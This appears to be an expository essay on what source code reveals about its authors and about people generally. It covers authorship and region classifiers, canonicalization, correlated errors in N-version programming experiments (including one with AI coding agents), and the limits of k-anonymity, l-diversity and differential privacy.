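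The inputs also included the programmer's continent and the program's running time and memory use. Abdullah's random forest used similar metrics without those three inputs and reached only 61.3% on a larger set of Codeforces programs. Both researchers inferred gender from first names, which adds errors. A classifier can probably detect gender in code by people outside its training data, but it's unclear how accurately.

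Researchers could measure the effect of repeated authors by randomly assigning each author to one of two invented regions and running the same experiment. Invented regions have no shared style, so consistent accuracy above 50% would have to come from recognising individual authors. Real attackers may have labelled code written by the people they are investigating, but they can then identify the author and look up the region, so the experiment adds nothing to what attribution research has already found.

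### What carries the signal, and what canonicalization removes

The most direct evidence of a programmer's native language is the words they choose. In *Is This Code Written in English?*, Pawelka and Jürgens (2015) observe that most comments and identifiers (the names of variables and functions) are in English, but some are in other languages. Such code is effectively undocumented for developers who cannot read the language. It also reveals information about its author, since a Portuguese comment is strong evidence that the person who wrote it speaks Portuguese.

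Canonicalization removes much of this evidence, though the Python tool by Barkhordar and Thapa leaves the names of top-level functions and all quoted text unchanged. Abdullah suggests that programmers from different regions may differ in currency formats, date conventions and the wording of error messages. Much of that is in quoted text, which the tool would leave in place.

Layout is unlikely to matter much for BERT. The version that Abdullah used lowercases everything and discards indentation and line breaks, so its 89.4% accuracy must come from names, comments, quoted text and the structure of the code. The random forest did not use the words and still reached 76.8%, though its metrics included the number of comments and blank lines, which canonicalization would also make uniform.

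An experiment by Zinnat comes closer to showing what would remain. It used 5,842 solutions to the nine Codeforces problems, half from the "Eastern" region (Asia) and half from the "Western" region (Europe and North America). With 16 inputs, including the author's gender, the best algorithm identified the region correctly 75.2% of the time. With only the six most informative inputs (memory use, running time, cyclomatic complexity and three measures calculated from the numbers of operators and operands), the best accuracy was still 73.6%.

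None of the six depends on comments, layout or the wording of names. Renaming `mid` to `v4` throughout a program does not change how many different names it contains, how often it branches or how much memory it needs. A tool that only renames variables and tidies the text would therefore leave almost all of this signal intact. More thorough rewriting rules, such as those Horlboge and colleagues use to simplify control structures, would probably weaken it. None of these researchers repeated a region experiment on canonicalized code, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

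Some of the signal may also come from the choice of task. People in different countries may start different kinds of GitHub projects, and a classifier could learn which projects are common where. Even in Zinnat's experiment, the two regions were equal in size only across all nine problems combined. If one problem was more popular in Asia, its typical running time and memory use would help identify Asian authors. Canonicalization can't hide the task, because it preserves what the program does.

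Differences in task undermine any claim that native language shapes how people write code. But they are not a flaw in a study of leakage, because an observer can infer an author's region from them as easily as from differences in style.

### How poor attribution can hide group leakage

The two kinds of leakage have a simple mathematical relationship. Let X be a program, A its author and G the author's group. If each author belongs to exactly one group, then G is a function of A, meaning that anyone who knows the author and the groups also knows which group is the right one. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

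I(X;A) = I(X;G) + I(X;A|G).

The left side is everything that the program reveals about its author. I(X;G) is what it reveals about the group, and I(X;A|G) is what it reveals about the author to someone who already knows the group. Mutual information is never negative, so

I(X;G) ≤ I(X;A).

A program that reveals nothing about its author also reveals nothing about the author's group. Group attributes can also be combined to identify an individual. For example, ten independent attributes that each divide 1,024 people in half would together single out one person.

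The inequality can fail for experience, because a person's level changes over time. Suppose every programmer writes half of their programs as a beginner and half as an expert, and each program reveals the level with certainty but nothing else about who wrote it. Each program then leaks 1 bit about experience and 0 bits about the author's identity. Treating each person at each level as a separate author restores the inequality.

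In practice, researchers usually report accuracy rather than mutual information, and near-chance accuracy is not the same as zero leakage. Suppose a corpus has 1,024 authors, 512 in each of two regions, and each is equally likely to have written a given program. The observer starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty about the author, 1 bit of which is uncertainty about the region. Every program contains one of two equivalent constructions. Authors in one region use the first construction in 89% of their programs, authors in the other region use the second in 89% of theirs, and nothing else in the code gives any clue to the author. After seeing the construction, the observer's uncertainty about the region is

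−0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11 ≈ 0.5 bits.

The code has therefore leaked 0.5 bits about the author, all of it about region. The observer can now guess the region correctly 89% of the time instead of 50%. The observer's best strategy for naming the author is to pick anyone from the likelier region, which is right 0.89/512 ≈ 0.17% of the time, compared with 1/1,024 ≈ 0.10% for pure guessing.

In a test with one program by each of 1,024 authors, the observer would on average assign 911 programs to the correct region but name only 1.8 authors correctly, compared with 1 by chance. Both leaks are the same size on the single-guess measure, log₂ 1.78 ≈ 0.83 bits. The author leak is harder to measure than the region leak because correct guesses are so rare that a single test can't reliably detect the difference from chance.

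A leak of half a bit is realistic. For two equally common groups, the 89.4% accuracy of Abdullah's BERT model implies a leak of at least 0.51 bits about the group, although repeated authors may have inflated the accuracy. The same number of bits can give a different accuracy. If half the programs revealed the region with certainty and the other half revealed nothing, the leak would be 0.5 bits, but the observer would be right only 75% of the time.

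A low attribution score can leave open whether code reveals a group attribute such as the author's region. In the anonymization experiments of Horlboge and colleagues, the adaptive attackers' lowest scores were 7% and 6% with 30 candidates, against the patched version of Tigress. Suppose 15 of the candidates had come from each of two regions. An attacker who knew the region for certain, and nothing else, would name the right person 1/15 of the time, or 6.7%. The attackers' scores are therefore compatible with complete disclosure of a two-way group attribute, but also with no disclosure of it, since the attackers may have learned something else. A researcher would have to test for the attribute itself to find out.

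### The homogeneity attack and l-diversity

Privacy researchers had already met this problem in tables of personal records. A table is k-anonymous if each person's record matches those of at least k−1 others on every attribute that an outsider could look up, such as age and postcode. Machanavajjhala and colleagues (2006), in *l-Diversity*, described a "homogeneity attack" on such tables. In their example, Alice knows her neighbour Bob's age and postcode and finds four hospital records that could be his. All four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his.

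Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, l-diversity, under which every set of indistinguishable records must contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In one version, the entropy of that attribute within each set must be at least log₂ l bits. This rules out sets in which nearly every record has the same value. If 99 of 100 patients have cancer and one has flu, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, below the 1 bit needed for l = 2.

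For code, the equivalent of matching records is a group of authors whom an attribution method cannot tell apart. A program that is 4-anonymous against that method still reveals the author's country if all four candidates live in Vietnam. The example with 1,024 authors also fails the entropy test for l = 2, because only 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the region remain.

l-diversity protects only the attributes that someone has listed as sensitive, as does its successor, t-closeness. A defender who makes sure that each set of authors includes several regions may still reveal that all of them are beginners.

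## Shared errors and choice of problems

Mixing authors from several regions can hide where a program's author comes from, but no mixture of human authors hides a habit that people everywhere share. Such a habit appears in a corpus as a frequency. Let f(X) be 1 if program X has some feature, such as the midpoint formula `(low + high) / 2`, and 0 if it doesn't. Pick an author A at random from a population of programmers, then pick one of that author's programs. The chance that it has the feature is

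r = E[P(f(X) = 1 | A)],

which averages each author's own rate over all authors.

A feature is a population-level regularity if its frequency r stays about the same when other members of the population replace the authors in the corpus, and differs from its frequency in a contrast corpus of programs that human authors did not shape. If the faulty sum appears in 90% of binary searches in both corpora, it may just be the shortest way to write the calculation. If it appears in 90% of those by human programmers but only 10% of those in the contrast corpus, the difference probably comes from people.

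These regularities include errors that many people make, the problems that people choose to solve, and explicit facts about people that programmers write into their code. Split a program into its task T and the way S in which it carries out that task, and let U be some fact about people in general. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

I(T,S;U) = I(T;U) + I(S;U|T).

The first term on the right is what the choice of problem reveals. The second is what the solution adds for an observer who already knows the problem, including what shared errors reveal.

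### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from research on N-version programming, a way of making software more reliable. Several teams independently write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The usual reliability calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, so two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand should fail together on only one in a million. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input.

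Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object by checking 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

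Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 output values with those of a reference program. Any difference or crash counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight programs failed on two of those.

Some coincident failures would happen by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

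P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇).

Let P₁ be the probability that exactly one program fails. The probability of a coincident failure is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. For these programs this gives about 127 coincident failures in a million tests, as the 2026 blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates. The observed number was ten times higher. Knight and Leveson measured the gap in standard deviations:

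z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)),

where K is the observed number of coincident failures and n the number of tests. The result was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Attending the same university may have made students slightly more likely to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same teachers. In the published tables, two programs from the same university failed together on an average of 15 inputs, and two from different universities on 11. If programs failed independently, both averages would be about 0.4. Most of the excess over that figure therefore also appears between people who had never met.

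Two of the faults show what the programmers had in common. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not when a computer rounds the numbers, so these programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The other fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction (an angle of 0 degrees) or in opposite directions (180 degrees), and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed.

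Different mistakes can cause coincident failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some programmers made logically equivalent errors, while others made apparently different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. A count of coincident failures can therefore overstate how similarly people think.

### The dispute over the experiment

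Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. They also objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was small and that the programs were classroom work. They said a six-version experiment at UCLA had produced different results.

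In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA experiment had never tested independence, because it counted identical faults, whereas a voting system depends on whether programs fail at the same time. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had also tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and the programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. A program by a student with more than ten years of professional experience had failures that coincided with those of a program by a student with none. John Kelly, one of the critics, was among the researchers who also rejected independence in a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities.

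The reply is convincing on independence, since none of the critics had data that contradicted the result. The critics' doubts about how far the result extends are more reasonable, and Knight and Leveson had themselves limited their conclusion to this one problem. They also never claimed that voting was useless. Groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs, which means that many of the errors were individual.

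The UCLA figures also suggest that testing may leave shared errors behind. The researchers found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, and another among only five faults that tests revealed afterwards. Knight and Leveson had suggested that this might happen because compilers and ordinary tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, well-tested code contains fewer errors, but a larger share of them are ones that many people make.

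### Why independent programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same input even if their authors work independently. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers in a population whose programs fail on input x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on x.

1. Choose two programmers independently. On a particular input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
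2. Now choose the input at random as well. A single version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Both versions fail with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the answer if failures are independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. If more programmers make mistakes on some inputs than on others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is one of those, so the next program is more likely to fail too.

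Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.001² = 0.000001. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of θ.

The factor of 100 depends only on the share of inputs that cause trouble. If a proportion c of programmers fail on a share q of inputs and nobody fails elsewhere, the ratio is

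qc² / (qc)² = 1/q.

The proportion c cancels out. If they affected 1% of inputs, an error that one programmer in ten makes and an error that nine in ten make would both produce joint failures at 100 times the independent rate. The excess over independence therefore measures how concentrated the failures are, but not how common the error is. How often a second program fails when the first has failed gives an estimate of that. For the error that one programmer in ten makes, this rate is E[θ²]/E[θ] = c, or 10%.

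### Errors on easy steps

The test for independence can miss an error that affects every input. Fuqun Huang, who applies the psychology of human error to software, reported such a case in 2016. Programmers in a contest had to write a program that drew a pattern resembling the Chinese character *jiong*, which took some thought because the pattern is built up by recursion or repetition. The program also had to print a blank line after each drawing. This instruction was explicit and easy to carry out, but 23 of the 55 programmers (41.82%) forgot it. With only 55 people, the rate in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 55%.

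Psychologists call this a post-completion error. People tend to forget a step that comes at the end of a task and isn't needed for its main goal, such as taking the original out of a photocopier once the copies are done. In Huang's contest, the drawing was the main goal and the blank line came after it.

A program without the blank line is wrong on every input. If there were no other errors, θ would be 0.42 for every input and its variance would be zero. Two randomly chosen programs would both be wrong 0.42², or about 18%, of the time, which is the rate expected if programs failed independently. A test for excess coincident failures would therefore miss this mistake, even though 42% of programmers made it.

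Another simple omission appears in a much larger collection. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, analysed programs from the Online Judge, a website with more than 2.5 million submissions to over 1,500 programming problems. One problem uses a rule that halves even numbers, and triples odd numbers and adds one, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers i and j, the program must find the longest such sequence that starts from any number between them. A natural solution is:

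```java
int longest = 0;
for (int n = i; n <= j; n++)
    longest = Math.max(longest, cycleLength(n));
```

This works for 1 and 10, where the answer is 20. But if the input gives 10 before 1, the loop never runs and the program outputs 0. A correct program has to swap the numbers, and 3,585 programs, 26% of those analysed, did not. Since i is larger than j in about half of all random pairs, this error alone would make two programs fail together only twice as often as independence predicts.

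Van der Meulen also found that the 8,069 incorrect first attempts at this problem failed in 1,012 different ways, where programs fail in the same way if they go wrong on the same set of inputs. Only a few of these patterns were common, and a few bugs largely determined the shape of θ. Across problems, failures were almost independent among unreliable programs and more correlated among reliable ones. This fits the idea that debugging removes individual errors first.

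Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Cognitive Framework for Modeling Coincident Software Faults*, asked when different programmers are likely to make the same error. They had 200 students independently solve the same problem with the same tool and language. They used a standard division of mental work into three levels. Skill-based work is largely automatic, such as typing a familiar statement. Rule-based work applies a known solution to a situation that looks familiar. Knowledge-based work means reasoning through something new.

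The students were most likely to make the same errors in rule-based work and unlikely to do so in skill-based work. Typing slips are fairly random, and people who reason through an unfamiliar problem can go wrong in many ways. But people who apply a familiar rule in the wrong place all get the same wrong answer. The faulty midpoint looks like this kind of error, since it applies a rule from school arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues also identified post-completion steps as places where independent work may do little to prevent shared errors.

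If shared errors follow known psychological patterns, they should be predictable before anyone writes the code. *HEDP* (2021) tested this with 55 contest programmers and five analysts. The analysts searched the requirements for situations known to cause human error. The method predicted the exact place and form of seven of the 22 types of defect that later appeared. These seven made up 75.7% of all the defects, and at least two people had introduced each of them. They also tended to persist through debugging. The figures leave out false alarms, so they show that many shared errors are predictable, but not how often a prediction is correct.

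Such errors also occur in professional work. In *Two Requirements Scenarios That Trigger Human Errors in Software Development*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2025) studied defects that an independent testing centre had recorded during the certification of ten aviation-related systems. They looked for post-completion errors and for errors of selectivity, in which people attend to what stands out instead of what matters logically. In these projects, requirements likely to trigger either kind of error led to corresponding defects in design and code. The cases show that experienced teams make these errors on real projects, but estimating how often would also require counting the similar requirements that caused no defects.

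### Does θ describe people or the task?

A high θ could mean that a step is hard for anyone or anything that attempts it. Knight and Leveson raised this possibility. When they asked their students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Brilliant and colleagues likewise took the equivalent errors as a sign that some parts were harder than others.

Shared errors can also come from a flawed specification. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, seven of which were similar across programs. Most of the seven were trivial and easy to detect, and the only two difficult ones were caused by ambiguities in the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think this explained their own results, because they had rewritten their specification after an earlier experiment exposed problems in it.

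Human expectations and attention explain the most common errors described above better than difficulty does. On this explanation, programmers expect the smaller number to come first, and their attention moves on once the main goal is done. Printing a blank line and swapping two numbers are both easy. In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues also found that the most frequent shared fault occurred at an easy, rule-based step rather than a hard one.

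Notation also affects errors. Van der Meulen found that Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes in loops of the form `for i := m to n`, while C and C++ programmers made many different mistakes in `for (i = m; i <= n; i++)`. Both loops make the computer do the same thing, but the C version gives the programmer more to get wrong. Van der Meulen's informal impression was that the programmer's country made little difference to errors.

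By definition, θ belongs to a task and a population together, so one can separate the two only by giving the same task to a different population. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in this way, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain. If population A has difficulty function θ_A and population B has θ_B, the chance that a random program from each fails on the same random input is

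P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if both populations tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Let A be human programmers and B a source of programs developed without human influence. Failures that are common in both populations suggest a cause in the task, while failures that are common only in A suggest a cause in people.

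AI coding agents are a possible source of such a comparison. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the 200 acceptance tests had 429 coincident failures in a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common fault was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is much too large if the points form a long, flat triangle. Ron and colleagues traced other failures to an ambiguity about how to compare angles.

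This result fits the view that geometry is hard for any programmer, but the agents had learned from human-written code and may have picked up the error there. A later section considers whether trained models reproduce human errors. For now, the strongest evidence that part of θ describes people comes from easy steps where psychology predicts an error.

### The problems people choose

Even a corpus of code without mistakes would contain information about people, because somebody had a reason to write each program. Alarm clock programs suggest that people sleep and need to wake at set times, shopping baskets that they buy things, and password checks that they keep secrets from one another. The share of programs serving each need also suggests how often people have that need and how much effort they will spend on it.

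A large corpus makes such proportions easy to learn. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether appointment reminders make up 1% of programs or 0.1%. In 1,000 randomly chosen programs, the observer would expect about ten reminders in the first case and one in the second. An observer who chose 1% whenever there were at least four, and 0.1% otherwise, would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either case. The observer needs only a rough idea of what each program does, without any names, comments or coding habits.

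The mix of problems in a code corpus gives a distorted picture of human needs. Programmers write many tools for other programmers, companies pay for software that makes money, and much code never becomes public. Whoever assembles the corpus then filters the code further. In van der Meulen's selection from the Online Judge, for instance, number theory was the largest category and text processing was small, probably because random test inputs for text problems are hard to generate. A model trained on such a corpus could overestimate people's interest in number theory. However, these distortions also come from human decisions, so an observer can still learn something about people from the mix, though what they learn is different.

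People also chose the contest puzzles on the Online Judge. One is called "Back to High School Physics", and even without the title, its formulas show what its author expected other people to have learned at school.

Research on scientific discovery gives some idea of how closely problems are tied to the people who work on them. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tried to predict discoveries such as new uses for known materials and drugs. Earlier models looked for connections in the content of papers. Sourati and Evans also modelled the distribution of scientists, with a network linking authors to the materials, drugs and properties they had written about. They then simulated random paths through it. If many short paths led from a property through authors to a material, scientists were well placed to think of connecting the two.

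Adding this information improved the prediction of future discoveries by up to 400% over models that used content alone, with the largest gains where relevant literature was sparse. In effect, the model predicted which ideas people would have and who would have them. Sourati and Evans could also reverse the preference to find promising ideas that scientists were unlikely to reach soon, which they called "alien" hypotheses.

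Mutual information is symmetric, so this result is also relevant to leakage. If knowing where scientists are reduces uncertainty about what they will discover, then seeing the discoveries reduces uncertainty about where the scientists are by the same number of bits. The same reasoning applies to programmers and the programs they choose to write. However, the study does not estimate the size of this effect in code. Its data were scientific papers with named authors, and an improvement in prediction does not convert directly into bits.

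### Facts about people written into programs

Some programs contain measurements of human beings. The JPEG image format is a good example, because it saves space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice. A JPEG encoder usually converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one value for brightness and two for colour. The brightness is

0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.

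Green counts about five times as much as blue because human eyes are much more sensitive to it. The encoder then splits the image into blocks of eight by eight values and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a uniform area to a very fine checkerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds the result. Larger numbers discard more detail.

The JPEG standard of 1992 includes an example table for brightness, based on experiments with human viewers. Its first row is

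16, 11, 10, 16, 24, 40, 51, 61.

The numbers rise towards the fine patterns, which people see less well, and the last entry in the table is 99. A pattern with strength 40 is stored as 4 with a divisor of 10, but it disappears with a divisor of 99, because 40/99 rounds to 0. The table for colour discards even more, with 99 in 51 of its 64 positions, since people see fine differences less clearly in colour than in brightness. The standard offers these tables only as examples, but many programs have copied them or scaled them up or down.

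Similarly, compact discs store 44,100 samples per second because people can hear frequencies up to about 20,000 hertz, and a recording needs more than two samples per cycle to capture a frequency. Programs also store typical reading speeds, retirement ages or the range of adult shoe sizes. Some of these "facts" are wrong, and then the program reveals what its author assumed about people. For example, some forms require a first name and a surname, as if everybody had both.

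What an observer can learn from a number depends on what else the observer knows. On its own, the JPEG table could reflect the lack of fine detail in most photographs rather than human vision. An observer with image data could check how much of the table this explains, and the remainder would be evidence about human eyes. A system that had only the 64 numbers and didn't know what the program was for would learn much less.

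### What survives canonicalization

Canonicalization cannot remove any of these traces if they depend only on program behaviour. Write b(p) for the behaviour of program p and Y(p) for the rewritten program. Canonicalization preserves behaviour, so

b(Y(p)) = b(p).

Anything that an observer could work out from b(p) can therefore also be worked out from Y(p). The data-processing inequality turns this into a limit on what rewriting can achieve. For any fact U about people,

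I(b(X);U) ≤ I(Y(X);U) ≤ I(X;U).

The right-hand inequality holds if the tool uses only the program. The left-hand inequality means that the leakage can never fall below what the behaviour alone reveals, though better tools can bring it closer to that minimum.

For example, a tool could rename every variable in the number-sequence program and replace the `for` loop with a `while` loop, but the program would still output 0 for the inputs 10 and 1. The programs from Huang's contest would still omit the blank line. A JPEG encoder would still compress images, which reveals the choice of problem, and would still discard the same fine detail. A tool could hide the 64 numbers by calculating them when the program runs, but anyone could recover much of the table by running test images through the encoder and examining the output.

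The inequality concerns how much information is present, not how easy it is to extract. Someone who only reads a heavily obfuscated program may miss an error that would be obvious from running it. The inequality does not guarantee that traces found only in the text will survive. A comment saying that users dislike waiting disappears when comments are removed, and a constant that the program never uses can disappear too.

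Removing duplicates can change how often an error appears in a corpus. Van der Meulen sorted the 3,585 programs without the swap into eight groups by the inputs on which they failed. Keeping one program from each group would leave only eight of these programs. The corpus would still show that programmers can omit the swap, but no longer that a quarter of them do.

Rewriting can also change an error when the programming language does not define what should happen. Java defines the result of an overflow, so every correct rewrite of the binary search must preserve the crash. In C, overflow of an ordinary signed integer is undefined behaviour, meaning the language sets no requirements for what the program does next. A compiler may assume that overflow never happens. It might calculate `low + high` in a wider register, where the sum fits, which would remove the error from the compiled program.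 With different settings, the same source code might crash.

Knight and Leveson found a similar case in Pascal. One programmer had forgotten to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in that memory location. In their tests the program failed 607 times in a million, but it would have behaved differently on some systems that clear memory first. For such a program, b(p) is a single fixed behaviour only once the compiler and machine are also specified, and a tool that follows only the rules of the language could either remove the error or leave it in.

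## What anonymity and privacy measures protect

Canonicalization cannot remove what a program's behaviour reveals, so a developer might turn to the formal privacy measures that statisticians and computer scientists use when they publish data about people. Each measure defines leakage as the difference between what an observer knows after a release and some baseline. The choice of baseline determines whether a population-level regularity, such as the blank line that 42% of Huang's contest programmers forgot, counts as leakage.

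### Dalenius's aim

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts a definition of disclosure that the statistician Tore Dalenius gave in 1977. He held that published statistics disclose a fact about a person if they let someone determine it more accurately than they could without the statistics. The person doesn't have to be in the data. If a reader expects one programmer in ten to forget the blank line, publishing the true rate of 42% improves the reader's guess about every programmer, so it discloses something about all of them. By the same standard, a human model in an AI system is a disclosure, since it helps the system predict what individuals will do.

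Dalenius himself thought that eliminating disclosure was not feasible and would put unreasonable limits on what statisticians could publish. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that no useful release can eliminate disclosure against every observer. In her example, Terry Gross's exact height is secret, but an observer knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which on its own reveals little. Once the observer can get women's average heights by nationality from a database, they can work out her exact height, even if she is not in the database.

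The proof constructs such a clue for any secret. Suppose a release will reveal an unpredictable two-digit number, 42, and Ana's age, 35, is secret. Someone who knows both numbers adds them, keeps the last two digits and tells the observer the result, 77. Before the release, 77 is equally compatible with every age from 0 to 99, so the observer has learned nothing about her age. After the release, the observer subtracts 42 from 77 and gets Ana's age.

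Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, gave a fuller version of the proof, which also covers noisy releases and answers that are only partly unpredictable. They concede that the attacker in the proof is arguably contrived, and they argue that the obstacle is the need for the release to be useful. A release of pure noise would meet Dalenius's aim, but nobody would learn anything from it. Cryptographers can achieve a comparable guarantee for encrypted messages because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper doesn't, whereas the analyst reading published statistics may also be the attacker.

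The theorem does not rule out a code corpus that teaches a model very little about people in general. It relies on a clue built to connect the release with a particular secret, and a model may never receive such a clue during training.

### Differential privacy

Since Terry Gross can lose her secret without being in the database, Dwork proposed measuring only the difference that a person's participation makes. The baseline is what the observer would have learned if that person's data had been missing or different. A randomized procedure K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's data and every set S of possible outputs,

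P(K(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D₂) ∈ S).

D₁ and D₂ can swap places, so the limit applies in both directions. With ε = 0, the output has the same probabilities whatever anyone contributes. With ε = 0.1, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* interprets the definition as a limit on an effect size, like the relative risks that medical researchers report, where the effect is that of one person's data on what happens because of the release.

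*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) describes differential privacy as a property of the algorithms that publish statistics. A fixed corpus cannot have this property, so nobody can calculate ε by examining one. A procedure that publishes whatever corpus it receives does not satisfy the definition for any finite ε, because changing one program makes the old output go from certain to impossible. A procedure can satisfy the definition if it adds enough randomness while it calculates a statistic, trains a model or generates a synthetic corpus. Later processing cannot weaken the guarantee, so a model that learns only from such a synthetic corpus has the same protection.

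Copying complicates this for code. Suppose Ana publishes a function and 500 other programmers paste it into their own work. Removing Ana's program leaves 500 copies, so the comparison between D₁ and D₂ understates her influence on the corpus. In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued more generally that a single record contains all the evidence of a person's participation only if the records are independent. Defenders of differential privacy answered that the definition does not assume independence. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* largely reconciles the two positions. The limit on the effect of a person's own record holds for any data, while independence allows a stronger conclusion about what an observer can infer. The guarantee would therefore cover the program Ana contributed, but not the traces of her style in other people's programs.

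### One error in a million programs

Suppose one million programmers contribute one program each, 42% of the programs contain the same error, and a publisher wants to release the error rate with ε = 0.1. Dwork's method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a value z is proportional to e^(−|z|/b), where the scale b sets the typical size of the noise.

1. Find the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change the answer. Changing one program out of a million changes the rate by at most 1/1,000,000, so Δ = 0.000001.
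2. Set b = Δ/ε = 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001.
3. Draw the noise once and publish the rate plus the noise.

The published rate will be within 0.0001 of 0.42 except about once in 22,000 releases. Even without noise, a million programs give only an estimate of the rate among programmers in general, with a sampling error of

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.0005.

The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.000014, which is about 35 times smaller, so adding it for privacy barely changes the regularity.

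The individual programmers are nevertheless well protected. An attacker who knows the other 999,999 programs and starts out 50% sure that Ana's program contains the error can be at most 52.5% sure either way after the release. But an observer can use the release to tell whether the rate among programmers in general is 42% or 41%, because the two values are about 20 sampling errors apart. The release therefore leaks practically the whole bit of information about which rate is correct.

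The publisher could try to hide the regularity with the same method by treating all the programmers as one group. Under Dwork's definition, a guarantee of ε for each person gives a group of c people a guarantee of cε. For a million people and ε = 0.1, the limiting factor is e^100,000, which is no protection. To give the whole group a guarantee of 0.1, the publisher has to divide 0.1 by the size of the group and use the result as the ε for each person.

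| People protected together | ε per person | Noise scale for the published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 10 |

With a noise scale of 0.01, the publisher could hide the joint contribution of a company with 1,000 programmers, and readers would still see a rate of roughly 42%. Hiding the joint contribution of everyone would take a noise scale of 10, although the rate itself lies between 0 and 1. The published figure might then be −7 or 12, and only about one release in 20 would fall in the possible range. This much noise would hide the regularity along with everything else the publisher measured this way. Dwork expected the guarantee to break down for large groups, because her aim was to disclose aggregate information about them.

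### Population-level facts as public knowledge

A dispute over the United States census led defenders of differential privacy to explain why they accept this. The Census Bureau planned to use differential privacy for its 2020 data. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the Bureau's differentially private data as with the 2010 census data. They concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

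Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* with an example about smoking. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that the 40-year-old Mr S smokes can conclude that he has an elevated risk. The studies did not violate his privacy, since researchers had established the link before he was born. If such inferences counted as violations, all of science would be an attack on privacy. The census predictions likewise apply a general relationship between surname, place and ethnicity, and the prediction for a person can change when that person moves across the country. On this view, Kenny and colleagues had shown that the protected data were still useful for statistics, as the Bureau intended.

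In 2011, Graham Cormode described the same gap as a contrast between personal privacy and population privacy. Differential privacy limits what a release reveals through a person's own record, but an attacker can still learn a general pattern from the release and apply it to that person. Cormode showed that such attacks can accurately infer sensitive attributes from realistic data.

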